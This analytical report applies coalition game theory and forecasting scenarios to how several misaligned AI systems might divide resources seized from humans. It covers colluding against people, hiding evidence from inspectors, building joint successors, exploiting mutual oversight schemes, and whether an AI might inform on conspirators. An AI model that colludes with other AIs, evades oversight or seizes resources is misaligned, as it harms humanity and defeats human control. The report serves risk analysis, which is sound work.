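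Guo and colleagues give an example in which agents earn about 0.10 each when two work together and about 0.02 each when three do. By the same formula, the three agents would earn about 0.31, 0.30 and 0.34 working alone, so the only Nash-stable outcome is for all three to stay apart. A high rate of stability in such a game does not necessarily show that the agents are good at holding a coalition together.

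The majority game shows how this test differs from one about dividing a prize. Suppose any two of three agents can win a prize of 1, and all members of a coalition must share equally. If agents 1 and 2 form a pair, they get 1/2 each. Agent 3 would rather join them and receive 1/3 than get nothing, so the pair fails the test. If all three are together, each gets 1/3 and would get nothing by leaving alone, so the grand coalition passes, even though any two could leave together and get 1/2 each.

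Guo and colleagues define a separate kind of stability that allows for groups leaving together, but the rates they report cover only single agents leaving. Shares are also always equal, so an excluded agent cannot offer anyone better terms. The experiment therefore leaves out both steps that make the core of the majority game empty.

The results do bear on how reliably models can judge coalitions. Guo and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's choices become close to random when two coalitions differ in value by less than about 0.15 per member, and Llama 3's when they differ by less than about 0.22. Their game included differences as small as about 0.08. Models that make such errors might misjudge a close balance of power or fail to identify which partner could later expel them.

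Consistency matters too, because a single changed answer can make a group unstable. If an agent gives the same answer to a close question 95 per cent of the time, six such answers will all stay the same only about 74 per cent of the time. An agent that always prefers the wrong group can still belong to a stable arrangement, and Guo and colleagues argue that stability depends more on consistency than on whether each choice is the best one.

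None of the other studies that Guo and colleagues review has language models compete to seize a prize and vote on how to divide it. Most work on language models as strategic players has used two-player games or groups with a fixed membership. One study used a model as a mediator that wrote compromise proposals, and another used models to detect alliances in Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation and war. Others have used models to estimate how much each member contributed to a team.

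#### Joint action by similar agents

Many AI agents might also act together without competing for a prize. Suppose several hundred copies of one model are taking the same test, and many of them help break into another company's computers to learn how the test is scored.

Such information differs from a fixed prize because an agent can pass it on and still have it. An extra participant would not reduce anyone's share, so the attackers would have no reason to keep their coalition small. If some agents did not take part, the others would not necessarily have excluded them.

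The copies would also share an aim, and players with the same aim count as one player in a game of division. An attack of this kind would therefore show that similar agents can work together, but not that rival AI systems could agree on how to divide what they took.

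## Would AI systems keep renegotiating the division?

Three AI systems that had taken resources from humans might be in the same position as the players in the majority game. If any two could take everything from the third, the core would be empty, and one might conclude that they would renegotiate without end. The argument rests on four premises:

- At least three AI systems have conflicting goals, and none can defeat the rest alone.
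- Any winning coalition can reassign the whole prize.
- No earlier agreement stops a system from joining a new coalition.
- Overturning a division costs little.

If any of these is false, some division may last. Even if all four are true, the bargaining may stop, because far-sighted players may refuse a better offer if accepting it would later leave them with nothing.

### How many rivals would there be?

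Whether AI systems would keep renegotiating depends on the number of separate goals, which may be much smaller than the number of systems. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares count any amount of machinery that does not seriously compete with itself as a single AI, even if it includes many copies. *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of a race between American and Chinese AI developers, likewise treats 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4 as one collective. The collective tries to preserve itself and gain resources, although individual copies do not care whether they are shut down.

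In the same scenario, medium-sized subdivisions of the collective also try to preserve themselves and expand their influence. If they wanted resources for themselves instead of for the collective, they would be separate players. An AI that seemed to have won outright could then face an empty core among its own parts.

The main rivals in *AI 2027* are one American and one Chinese system. If each needs the other's consent, any split between them is in the core. If one can defeat the other, it takes everything. Neither case leads to endless renegotiation.

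AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a follow-up scenario with three AI systems. Agent-4 has escaped from its American developer and runs in more than a dozen countries. Deep-2 belongs to a Chinese company but secretly pursues its own goals. Elara-3 is American and mostly does what its developers intended. The three agree to give Deep-2 50 per cent of space and Agent-4 25 per cent, while Elara-3 will manage the remaining 25 per cent for the United States and its allies.

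If any two of these systems could defeat the third, the agreement would be easy to overturn. Agent-4 and Elara-3, for example, hold half of space between them and could double their shares by excluding Deep-2. But Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose an all-out war against Elara-3 and the United States, so this is not a majority game. Those two also join forces before the talks begin and negotiate as one side. Elara-3 accepts less than its strength would justify because it wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause.

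Elara-3 could still try to split its opponents by offering Deep-2 60 per cent of space to abandon Agent-4. Elara-3 could then keep 40 per cent, and both would gain. Nobody makes such an offer in the scenario.

Conflicting goals do not always produce an empty core either. Agent-4 and Deep-2 care little about Earth and are happy to leave it to Elara-3. Suppose that player 3 wants only Earth and players 1 and 2 want only the rest of space. If player 3 gets Earth and the other two divide space, no pair can make both its members better off. Player 1 might want player 3's help against player 2, but has nothing more that player 3 wants. The division is no longer stable if player 3 has any use for space, as Elara-3 does.

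### Can a coalition reassign everything?

Some resources are easier to reassign than others. A new owner could put raw materials or general-purpose computer chips to almost any use, but a factory that one system designed for its own purposes may be worth little to another. Energy can't be reassigned once it has been used, so if the systems consume most of the prize quickly, they will have little left to renegotiate.

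In the AI Futures Project scenario, the three systems agree on shares in 2027, but most of the prize is in space, which they settle only in later decades. Until then, changing the division requires only enough power on Earth to decide who may leave and where they may go. Once each system has occupied its own region, distance may make an attack difficult, so the agreement is easiest to overturn before anyone has collected a share.

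### Why agreements must hold and also break

Cooperative game theory assumes that the members of a coalition can make an agreement and carry it out. Endless recontracting also requires that they can break an agreement. Suppose players 1 and 2 have agreed on the division (1/2, 1/2, 0), and player 3 offers player 2 the division (0, 3/4, 1/4). Player 2 must be free to break the agreement with player 1, yet player 3 must be able to rely on player 2 to keep the new one.

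| How long agreements hold | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Not at all | Coalitions may be unable to act together, so a pair may not be able to seize the prize |
| Until the members have seized the prize and taken their shares | Each new coalition can replace the last |
| Permanently, unless every member agrees to a change | The first winning coalition's division lasts |

The middle row is possible even if nobody can make a binding promise, because players 2 and 3 need to cooperate only while they are attacking player 1. Neither can win alone, so each has a reason to finish the attack. They can take their shares as they advance, so neither has to trust the other to hand over a share later. Afterwards, neither can rob the other without finding a new partner.

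The alliance between Agent-4 and Deep-2 works partly in this way. According to the AI Futures Project, each does best to cooperate while that is useful and defect as soon as it can seize power alone. Neither ever gets that chance, so they continue to cooperate. In the majority game, however, a player that needs a partner can always switch to a different one.

If the systems can make irrevocable agreements, the first winning coalition to sign one ends the cycle. The players then compete before anyone signs. Because each fears being left out, players 1 and 2 may quickly accept half each instead of waiting for a better offer from player 3. Their agreement must also forbid either of them from making a later deal with player 3 without the other's consent, because a promise only to share what they have seized would leave player 2 free to help player 3 seize it again.

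#### The same dispute in economics

Economists have argued about a similar problem since 1981. The Coase theorem holds roughly that people who can bargain freely and without cost will reach an efficient arrangement, whoever starts with the legal rights. Aivazian and Callen objected that this may fail when the core is empty. *The Empty Core or the Empty Theorem* (Vind, 1992) explains their example of three firms, in which some coalition could always earn more than it receives. The three firms can earn $40,000 together, while the three possible pairs can earn $15,000, $31,000 and $36,000. Each firm belongs to two pairs, so $40,000 is too little to give every pair what it could earn, because the pairs' earnings add up to $82,000, more than twice that amount.

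Coase suggested that the problem would disappear once bargaining had a cost, as it always does in practice. Aivazian and Callen replied that such costs could make the problem worse. But they accepted that penalty clauses and binding contracts could lead to an efficient result even when the core is empty. Guzzini and Palestrini, in *The empty core in the Coase theorem*, consider Aivazian and Callen's analysis correct but add that when bargaining would otherwise be endless, a party that changes an existing arrangement may damage its reputation.

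How much protection this gives depends on who signed the agreement. Suppose that any player who breaks an agreement loses an amount r.

- If players 1 and 2 have agreed to take half each, player 3 needs only one of them to break the agreement. The new pair gets 1 − r, compared with the 1/2 its members held before, so it gains unless r is at least 1/2.
- If all three have agreed on equal thirds, both members of any new pair must break the agreement. They get 1 − 2r, compared with the 2/3 they held before, so r needs to be only 1/6.

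It is unclear why a good reputation would be worth that much after a takeover. With only three systems, player 2's possible partners are player 1, whom it betrayed, and player 3, who gained from the betrayal. Player 3 may be wary of player 2 but still prefer a risky partner to being left out.

### Would inspecting one another's minds help?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to have ways of making agreements that humans lack. The systems might inspect one another's minds to check for honesty or, if that proved too hard, redesign themselves so that others could easily see they were trustworthy. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this might be a lot of trouble, but think the benefits could be enormous, because reliable trust would make many new deals possible.

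Inspection by itself does not make an agreement binding. Player 1 might learn from it that player 2 would leave for a better offer, but still could not prevent it. Players 2 and 3 could also inspect each other before forming a new pair. If every pair can establish trust equally easily, the core remains empty.

Redesign could change the result. If player 2 altered itself so that it would never abandon player 1, player 3 could offer nearly the whole prize and still be refused. Player 1 would have to be sure of several things before relying on this:

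- The mind it inspected is the one that controls player 2's factories and weapons.
- Player 2 has no hidden copies that could act on its behalf.
- Player 2 will not later change itself back.
- The commitment rules out indirect betrayal, such as standing aside while player 3 attacks.

In the AI Futures Project scenario, the US government orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other for hidden hostile goals, with access to each other's memories and records. Agent-4 has already removed the clearest evidence from its records. Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is hostile, but the human experts find the results ambiguous. The scenario is fiction and not evidence about real systems, but it illustrates the difference between detecting deception and proving it to someone else. Two AI systems making a deal would need to convince only each other.

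#### Agreement without a signed deal

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* suggests that very capable AI systems might cooperate even if human supervision prevented them from making a binding deal. Each would know that the others reason as it does, so if it decided to join a conspiracy and then divide the gains honestly, it could expect the others to decide the same.

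In the majority game, this reasoning favours keeping an equal division. The cycle of offers gives each system a third of the prize on average, which is what each would get if all three refused every offer. Even small losses from fighting would therefore make refusal better for all three.

The argument is weaker once the systems are in different positions. At (1/2, 1/2, 0), player 3 has nothing to lose from a new division, but players 1 and 2 could each lose their half. A system that expects to become stronger than the others also has less reason to think they will make the same decision it does.

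### A joint successor

The systems could build a new AI to replace them instead of trusting one another. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems, Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, persuade their governments to accept this plan in 2029. The two AIs design a successor, Consensus-1, that inherits their goals, though humans believe it will want both countries to flourish. Both countries replace their existing systems with Consensus-1, which then has no rival.

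An appendix to *AI 2027* explains why neither side would need to trust the other. The two sides replace their old systems gradually, and each checks that the other is doing the same. If one side defects when the replacement is 30 per cent complete, it has to fight all of its opponent's infrastructure and the 30 per cent of its own that already runs the new AI. If the two sides were equally strong to begin with, the defector would have a strength of 0.7 against 1.3. Either side could hide some computers, but the new AI would search for them.

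Unequal strength weakens this protection. A side three times as strong as the other can still win if it defects before the replacement is one-third complete. At one-third, it has given up 1 of its 3 units of strength to the successor, and its remaining 2 only equal the combined strength of the successor and the weaker side.

#### Who would take part?

With three or more systems, some of them could build a successor without the rest. Suppose three equally strong systems plan a successor that will give each of them a third of the prize. Two of them could instead build one that gives them half each and leaves the other system with nothing. Bargaining over the successor's instructions would therefore have the same empty core as bargaining over the prize.

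This danger passes once the joint successor controls enough hardware. Suppose that n equally strong systems each hand over a fraction f at the same pace. If all but one of them then defect, they have (n − 1)(1 − f)/n of the total strength. The successor and the remaining system have the rest. The defectors cannot win once their part is no more than half, which means that

f ≥ (n − 2)/(2(n − 1))

| Systems | Fraction each must hand over before no group can win by defecting |
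|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 3/8 |
| 9 | 7/16 |

Two equal systems are protected from the start, because neither can defeat the other. Larger groups go through a dangerous period at the beginning, and the more systems there are, the longer it lasts.

Two systems could also use this method against the third. Once players 1 and 2 have merged or built a joint successor, they are in effect one player with two-thirds of the total strength. Player 3 can no longer win either of them over, so the bargaining ends with player 3 excluded. In the AI Futures Project scenario, Agent-4 and the Chinese system form something like a corporate merger well before they negotiate with Elara-3, with hundreds of thousands of copies of both working throughout the Chinese company.

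#### What would the successor do?

The systems would also have to decide how the successor should combine their goals. Suppose it maximises a weighted sum, and each system values every additional unit of resources equally. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the successor would give everything to the system with the larger weight, because each unit given to that system adds slightly more to the sum. Two systems that wanted a nearly even division would do better to specify the shares directly.

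The AI Futures Project scenario takes this second approach. Its version of Consensus-1 enforces the agreed shares of space, much as a government enforces property rights, rather than replacing the three systems' goals with a mixture. But anything strong enough to protect each system from the others could probably take everything itself, so the systems have to trust the enforcer they built instead of one another.

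AI systems may have good reason to doubt that they can build a successor that will keep their agreement. According to *AI 2027*, designing such a successor is impossible today but will be easy once someone has solved the problem of giving a superintelligence the intended goals. In the follow-up scenario, the three AIs are fairly but not completely certain that they have built their agreement into their successor, Consensus-1. Manufacturing enough chips that can run only Consensus-1 also takes nearly a year, during which the agreement could collapse.

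### Costly attacks and bargaining rules

Systems without a joint successor might still be safe if attackers would lose enough in a war. But if the systems were good at predicting the outcome of a war, the weaker side might surrender without fighting, and the attackers would avoid the losses that were supposed to deter them from changing the division.

A system might prevent this by committing to destroy whatever others tried to take. If every system could make such a threat credible, any division, however unequal, would be safe because attackers would gain nothing. But others would doubt the threat if the system could still save something by surrendering, so making it credible would require the same kind of verifiable redesign as a promise of loyalty. A surprise attack might also disable the system before it could carry out its threat.

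The systems could instead agree on bargaining rules, such as one that gives each of them a veto over any change. But a pair strong enough to take the prize could ignore such a rule unless the others could punish the pair.

The expectation of being left out later could serve as the punishment. In the earlier example of two partners who share equally, each refuses even the largest bribe if it expects the others to leave it out after it accepts and its patience, δ, is above 3/5. AI systems might be very patient. *AI 2027* describes Agent-5 as caring more about reliability than speed, because starting to colonise space a few years later would reduce what it could eventually reach by only a tiny fraction.

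Fast renegotiation could make such an agreement more stable, because the sooner the others can respond, the less time a disloyal partner keeps its bribe. If a new division takes a day to arrange, a system that accepts nearly the whole prize may keep it for only a day before the others exclude it.

This reasoning fails if the system can use a brief advantage to become permanently stronger. Patience also matters less if the agreement will probably not last. If an outside rival has more than a 40 per cent chance in each period of becoming dominant and taking everything, even partners who do not otherwise care about delay should accept the largest bribe, since δ can be no higher than the probability that the agreement survives the period.

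### What would renegotiation mean for humans?

If three AI systems kept renegotiating their shares, they would still hold the whole prize between them, and humans would get nothing back. If humans were dummy players, unable to help any coalition win, no system would need to offer them anything to overturn the current division.

AI systems that wanted to seem trustworthy to one another might not have to treat humans fairly. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to a farmer who takes eggs from a hen. Someone who sees this does not conclude that the farmer steals from people. Similarly, an AI system could take human property and still keep its agreements with other AIs.

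If the systems fought over the division, humans could lose more than they had lost in the takeover. A war might destroy power stations and farmland that humans still depended on, even if none of the systems wanted to harm them. In the AI Futures Project scenario, even preventing a war by agreement causes harm. Inspectors shut down about 90 per cent of the world's computing power for AI, the economy falls into disarray, and governments carry out extensive surveillance. If the agreement failed, Agent-4 and Deep-2 would go back to trying to take over the world.

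A stable agreement among AIs would not necessarily protect humans either. In *AI 2027*, two AI systems avoid war by building Consensus-1, which kills nearly all humans in 2030 because they are in the way of its expansion.

The prospect of fighting over the prize could help humans if it discouraged the AIs from taking over in the first place. Suppose three systems are certain that they could seize the prize but expect to destroy a fraction c of it in later fights, leaving each with (1 − c)/3 on average. If they would otherwise get nothing, they still gain from the takeover unless the fighting destroys everything. If each could have a tenth of the prize without a takeover, they would lose by taking over when c is above 0.7.

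## Would weaker AI systems be left out?

An AI system can be weak because it has few resources or because no coalition needs its help to win. A system with 3 per cent of the total strength can be as useful to a coalition as one with 49 per cent, while in another group a system with 10 per cent can be useless. Many models predict that the winners will exclude a system that no coalition needs. Their predictions differ for a system that has few resources but can decide who wins, and some models predict that the others will exclude the strongest system instead.

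### How often a coalition needs a player

Suppose the players' strengths add up to 100 and a coalition needs more than half to win. If three players have 49, 48 and 3, any two can win, so the player with 3 is as useful as the others. If four players have 30, 30, 30 and 10, any two of the first three can win without the fourth. The fourth and one of the others have only 40 together, so the fourth is a dummy player.

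The Shapley–Shubik index measures this difference. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed it in 1954, in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*. It is the Shapley value applied to voting games: the probability that a player is pivotal, or completes a winning coalition, when the players join in random order. For player i in a game with n players, it is

Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

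The sum covers every coalition S that does not include i, and s is the number of players in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. The second bracket is 1 if i's arrival turns S into a winning coalition and 0 otherwise.

When the players' strengths are 49, 48 and 3, the second player to arrive is always pivotal. Each player comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has an index of 1/3. When the strengths are 30, 30, 30 and 10, the second strong player to arrive is always pivotal, so each strong player has an index of 1/3 and the weakest player has an index of 0.

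A dummy player can become useful without gaining any strength. If the four players had 40, 25, 25 and 10, the two with 25 could beat the strongest only with the weakest player's help, and the weakest player's index would be 1/12. Numbers and Shapes' *Voting power* describes a similar case in the early European Economic Community. Luxembourg had one vote but could never affect the result, because a proposal needed 12 votes and every other member had an even number of votes. If another country had joined with one vote, it and Luxembourg together could have affected the result.

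Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, warns that an index of this kind may be little help in predicting a particular decision, which also depends on the players' interests, skills and friendships. For dividing a prize, Napel considers the nucleolus a better guide. This allocation makes the largest shortfall of any coalition as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. In both examples, the nucleolus gives the same numbers as the index.

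### When shares follow strength

If partners share in proportion to their strength, a weak player who can complete a winning coalition is an attractive partner because it takes only a small share. The player with 48 would get 94 per cent of the prize by joining the player with 3, but only 49 per cent by joining the player with 49. The player with 3 also does slightly better with 48 than with 49. These two therefore choose each other and exclude the strongest player, as in the earlier example of five parties. In the other group, the player with 10 gains nothing by taking a small share, because it cannot help anyone win.

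Wissink, van Beest and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation*. In groups of three, people played landowners with 4, 3 and 2 acres. A developer would pay €100,000 for at least five acres, so any two landowners could make the sale. The table shows which pairs formed.

| Pair | Laboratory (52 groups) | Online (80 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 acres | 35 | 52 |
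| 4 and 2 acres | 15 | 22 |
| 4 and 3 acres | 2 | 6 |

The player with the least land was in more than 90 per cent of the coalitions, while the player with the most was in about a third. In their first offers, players with 4 acres claimed about 60 per cent of the money for themselves, and players with 2 acres claimed about 42 per cent. In the laboratory, the strongest player was in the winning pair in 9 of the 15 groups where it claimed less than the player with 3 acres, but in only 7 of the 26 where it claimed more.

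Each group played only once, and the effect might fade with practice. In *Power illusion in coalitional bargaining*, Maaser, Paetzel and Traub (2019) gave players different numbers of votes but equal real power, and found that the early effects of the extra votes shrank or vanished with experience.

Partners' shares also depend on the order in which they make commitments. In *Commitment timing in coalitional bargaining* (Kamm and Siegenthaler, 2022), 432 students negotiated on behalf of parties with one to three members. When parties could commit to a coalition before anyone could commit to a division, their shares were roughly proportional to their votes. Otherwise, the shares depended more on how useful each party was for forming different majorities. In every version, coalitions rarely included a party they did not need.

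If AI systems bargained over shares before choosing partners, the system with 3 could therefore ask for as much as the others. Each system might demand half the prize, as in Morelli's model, and any two could exclude the third.

### When partners can expel one another

In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, three players with 49, 48 and 3 units of power all stay in the coalition, because if any two expelled the third, the stronger of the two would then expel the other. The weakest player is therefore not expelled, but it receives only 3 per cent of the prize.

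With strengths of 30, 30, 30 and 10, two of the equal players can expel everyone else and then rule together, since neither can expel the other. A small change in strength can bring the weakest player into the winning coalition. If the strengths are 31, 30, 29 and 10, no two players can trust each other, because the stronger could expel the weaker. The weakest self-enforcing coalition with a majority is then 30, 29 and 10. The strongest player gets nothing, and the player with 10 gets 14 per cent. Its strength was not needed for the victory, but afterwards it and the player with 29 can together stop the player with 30 from expelling them.

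*Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) gives an example from the same model in which four players with 20, 11, 7 and 3 all stay. The players with 11 and 7 have only 18 between them, so they need the weakest player to hold off the strongest.

Polborn and Polborn then change the model so that the stronger side is more likely to win but not certain to. A player may now join an attack even if it expects to fight its partner afterwards, because it has a chance of winning both fights. They find that lasting peace is fairly rare, and that the two weakest of three players may unite against the strongest, or the two strongest against the weakest.

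In the group with 49, 48 and 3, suppose the chances of winning are proportional to the squares of the two sides' strengths. The two strongest players are almost certain to defeat the weakest. If they then fight each other for the whole prize, they can expect 51 and 49 per cent on average, compared with 49 and 48 per cent if all three keep the peace. Both gain, so they attack the weakest player. With fourth powers instead of squares, the player with 48 could expect only 47.9 per cent and would refuse to join the attack.

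Even then, the weakest player might not be safe. Polborn and Polborn show that the middle player can sometimes attack the strongest without first finding a partner. The weakest player joins in because otherwise it would probably have to face the strongest alone. The middle player is then the most likely to end up with everything.

### When wealth is power

If the four players' strengths are also their shares of the wealth, the player with strength 10, who holds 0.1 of the wealth, has no protection in the pillage game. A stable division can contain only shares of 0, 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, so a player who starts with 0.3 must reach at least 1/2 to gain. The poorest player and one richer player together hold only 0.4, which is too little to impose a change on the other two. The only stable divisions that a group can impose directly therefore give half each to two of the three richer players.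 The poorest player loses everything, and so does the third richer player.

The player with 0.03 in the other group has better prospects because it is an essential player. Together with the player who has 0.48, it could impose a stable division that gives it a quarter or even half of the wealth. But the two richest players could also take everything it has.

The table compares the predictions for both groups, with the four players' strengths made slightly unequal.

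| Assumption | Who gets nothing among 49, 48 and 3 | Who gets nothing among 31, 30, 29 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares depend on how much others need a player | Any one of the three | 10 and any one of the others |
| Shares are proportional to strength | 49 | 31 and 10 |
| Partners can expel one another, and the stronger side always wins | Nobody | 31 |
| Partners can expel one another, and chances follow the squares of strength | 3, then 48 or 49 | Not covered by the three-player model |
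| Wealth is power | Any one of the three, or nobody | 10 and any one of the others |

### What would decide the matter for AI systems?

The models describe abstract players and the experiments involved people, so applying either to AI systems is an inference. Whether weaker systems were left out would depend on several facts that the models take as given.

#### How unequal they are

A system with more than half the total strength can exclude all the others, which are then dummy players. If no system has that much, a weak one may still be needed to form a winning coalition.

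A weak system might also be unable to use the safest kinds of agreement. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans could not join AIs in building a successor that all of them trusted, because humans could not tell an honest design from one meant to cheat them. An AI system much less capable than its partners could have the same problem. Even if it had enough computing power to decide who wins, it might have no way to check what the others were offering in return for its support.

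#### Whether copies count as one player

Yudkowsky and Soares write that whether copies of an AI count as one AI or many is probably "more semantic than substantive". In a game of dividing resources, copies count as separate players only if they compete with one another.

If one of the systems with 30 splits into two rivals with 15 each, the strengths become 30, 30, 15, 15 and 10. The system with 10 is then no longer a dummy player, because it can turn a losing coalition of 30 and 15 into a winning one.

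| System | Index before the split | Index after the split |
|---|---|---|
| Each system that still has 30 | 1/3 | 3/10 |
| The system that split | 1/3 | 2/15 for each half, or 4/15 in total |
| The system with 10 | 0 | 2/15 |

Splitting can also raise a player's total index. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with three players who have 2 votes each. If a proposal needs all 6 votes, a player who splits into two raises its total index from 1/3 to 1/2, because each half now has a veto. If a proposal needs only 5, the same split lowers the total to 1/6. The paper proves that splitting in two can never double a player's index, but can divide it by as much as (n + 1)/2, where n is the number of players before the split. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) adds that when several large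 players split, their total index cannot exceed twice their share of the votes.

A system probably could not get a larger share of captured resources by making copies of itself under different names. This works when a voting rule gives each name its own share, but rivals who knew that two copies had the same goal could treat them as one.

Taking over another system could be more useful. Aziz and colleagues show that a player never lowers its Shapley–Shubik index by annexing another. If the system with 48 seized the computers of the system with 3, it would have 51 and could win alone. A weak system that others need as a partner could therefore also become a target. The system with 10 in the other group would be a less attractive target, because a rival that grew from 30 to 40 by seizing its computers would still need a partner.

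#### Whether anyone can measure their strength

Several of these predictions depend on differences in strength of one or two points in a hundred. AI systems may not know one another's strength that precisely, especially if some hide part of it.

Uncertainty can help a weak system, because no system is strictly a dummy player when the stronger side might lose. Suppose two systems with strengths of 30 each fight two others with 30 and 10, and each side's chance of winning is again proportional to the square of its total strength. The first two win 69 per cent of the time. If the system with 10 changes sides, they win 84 per cent of the time with its help, so they could offer it up to 15 per cent of the prize and still do no worse on average. If it would otherwise have stayed neutral, its help raises their chance of winning by less than 5 percentage points, and it can expect a much smaller offer.

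#### Whether excluded systems can sabotage or inform

A system that cannot help anyone win may still be able to do damage. If it could destroy a tenth of the prize, the winners would be better off giving it any share smaller than a tenth than letting it carry out the threat. Like the earlier threats to destroy the prize, this one works only if the winners believe it and cannot disable the system first.

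A weak system could gain more power from information than from sabotage. Suppose several AI systems are planning a takeover that would fail if humans learned of it in time. Any system that knows the plan can stop it by warning humans, so even one with few resources has a veto. The others would have to promise the weak system a share or keep the plan secret from it.

The weak system loses its veto once the takeover has succeeded, because a warning can no longer stop it. If the system is then a dummy player, the others no longer need to give it a share. A system that foresaw this would want its share in advance or a promise the others could not break, and might warn the humans if it got neither.

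## Could a human faction belong to the winning coalition?

A government, a company or some other group of people might ally with some AI systems against others. The human faction could earn a share of the captured resources by helping its allies win, or by keeping them from expelling one another afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans would be too weak to matter. Other writers think at least one AI system might get more from siding with people than from joining a takeover. Some economists and lawyers argue that an AI might gain more by trading with humans, or taxing them, than by seizing everything they own.

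### Would humans have enough leverage?

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city where, by law, mice own most of the property and make all the big decisions by running over a board with options written on it. The human residents are supposed to obey. They predict that the humans would end up with almost all the real power, although nobody could say when the revolution would happen or what form the new government would take. They expect human ownership of most of the Earth to be just as unstable once AI systems are far more capable than people.

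The analogy with mice depends on how large the difference in ability is between people and AI systems. Unlike mice, people could shut down a power station or warn one AI system that another is plotting, while they still ran the power stations and data centres that AI systems needed. The analogy fits much better once the AI systems have their own factories and power supplies.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people could stay in control by paying AI systems to inform on one another. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, another page of the If Anyone Builds It supplement, they compare this plan to a city in which a few children govern several factions of sociopaths. The children use a chest of treasure to reward anyone who reports a plot. This probably stops working once the sociopaths can take the chest.

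### Could one AI system side with humans?

Several people debated this question online in July 2025. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had argued that the scenario *AI 2027* underestimated how well people could defend themselves. Kokotajlo (2025), one of the scenario's authors, reposted the critique on the forum LessWrong and replied to it in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. In the comments, Lukas Finnveden, an AI risk researcher, wrote that several hostile superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils.

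A commenter called GideonF objected that one of the three AIs might instead offer to use humanity's resources to defeat the other two, in return for 80 per cent of everything that could eventually be reached in space. It could expect only a third from an equal split among the AIs.

Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, asked why the AIs would conspire with one another rather than with some human group. If even one AI sided with humans, it could expose the rest.

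A human faction might need to offer such an informer only a small share of the prize. As a rough calculation, suppose that three AI systems plan a takeover that has an even chance of success, and that each will get a third of the prize if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Each system's expected share is 1/6, so a human faction could win one over by guaranteeing it more than that. With ten conspirators splitting the prize equally, the expected share falls to 1/20, and the humans still need only one informer.

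The share humans must offer also depends on how much the AIs value additional resources. Davidson pointed out that humans need not offer a large fraction if each extra unit is worth less to an AI than the one before. For instance, if an AI values a share at the square root of its size, a guaranteed 1/12 is worth as much to one of the three conspirators as a 50% chance of 1/3.

#### Whose promises are more credible?

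Davidson thought humans might have an advantage in making deals because they could use courts and laws that they intended to keep. An AI planning a takeover would be preparing to break the law and deceive people, so other AIs would have less reason to believe its promises. Davidson compared this to revolutions whose leaders turn on one another after undermining the rule of law. But the advantage was uncertain, because AI systems might have ways of binding themselves that humans did not know about or refused to use.

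Finnveden favoured offering deals to AI systems but did not think this would reliably prevent a takeover:

- Humans might not offer enough. Even if credible offers of a large share of future resources would prevent a takeover, Finnveden put the chance that humans would make them below 50 per cent.
- Humans might not be able to judge what the AIs told them. Sufficiently capable systems could accuse one another of plotting, or propose safeguards that left humans powerless, and people might not know which of them to believe.
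- The AIs might not need to trust one another's promises, because they could arrange for each of them to keep some bargaining power after the takeover.

Davidson agreed that superintelligent AIs would eventually become good at making useful deals and that humans might not, but said that only a few people, not all of humanity, would have to agree to a payment. Finnveden replied that a few individuals would find it hard to give an AI lasting power. They would probably need a government's support to give it legal rights that nobody would later reverse, or weapons to enforce a bargain. An AI with modest wants, however, might settle for a large amount of bitcoin.

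Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, rejected the idea of a deal with a superintelligence. Ruthenis argued that humans could neither enforce such a deal nor check that it was genuine, and that the AI would betray them when it no longer needed them. Any tools it supplied for checking its honesty would contain hidden flaws. Even if it offered a mathematical proof, it might exploit an error in the software that verified the proof or in how people understood it.

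This objection is stronger against a lasting alliance than against a payment for information. An informer delivers its evidence first and then has to trust the humans to pay. People may also be able to check some of the evidence themselves. Davidson's examples are an AI that tried to copy itself out of its developer's computers and one that hid answers it knew. Conspirators who foresaw this might use only plans too complicated for an informer to explain, but that would limit what they could do.

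Paying for information also leaves the informer in place. If it has goals of its own and its rivals are gone, it may be the next to attempt a takeover.

### A worked example with three AI systems

Suppose three AI systems have powers 3, 4 and 5 and a human faction has power h. These numbers are illustrative. The calculation is original to this report and uses the recursive rule of Acemoglu and colleagues for self-enforcing coalitions, with resources shared in proportion to power and no vote for outsiders.

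If h is below 1, the three AI systems rule and the humans get nothing. If h is between 1 and 5, the humans rule with the AI systems of strengths 3 and 4, and the strongest AI gets nothing. The exceptions are h = 3 and h = 4, because two equally strong players could then safely drop the third member of the coalition. The table gives the shares when h is 1.5.

| Player | Share if the three AI systems rule | Share if the humans replace the strongest AI |
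|---|---|---|
| AI with 3 | 25% | 35% |
| AI with 4 | 33% | 47% |
| AI with 5 | 42% | 0 |
| Humans with 1.5 | 0 | 18% |

The human share is 1.5/8.5, or about 18 per cent. The systems with 3 and 4 both prefer this coalition because the humans take less of the prize than the strongest AI would.

The two weaker AI systems, with power 4 and 3, don't need the humans to win. Their combined power is 7, while the strongest AI and the humans together have only 6.5, so the humans are a dummy player in the fight itself. But if the two systems won alone, the stronger of them would then expel the other. The humans can prevent this by siding with the weaker one, provided their power, h, is greater than 1, the gap between the two systems. Once h passes 1, the human share jumps from nothing to about 12 per cent.

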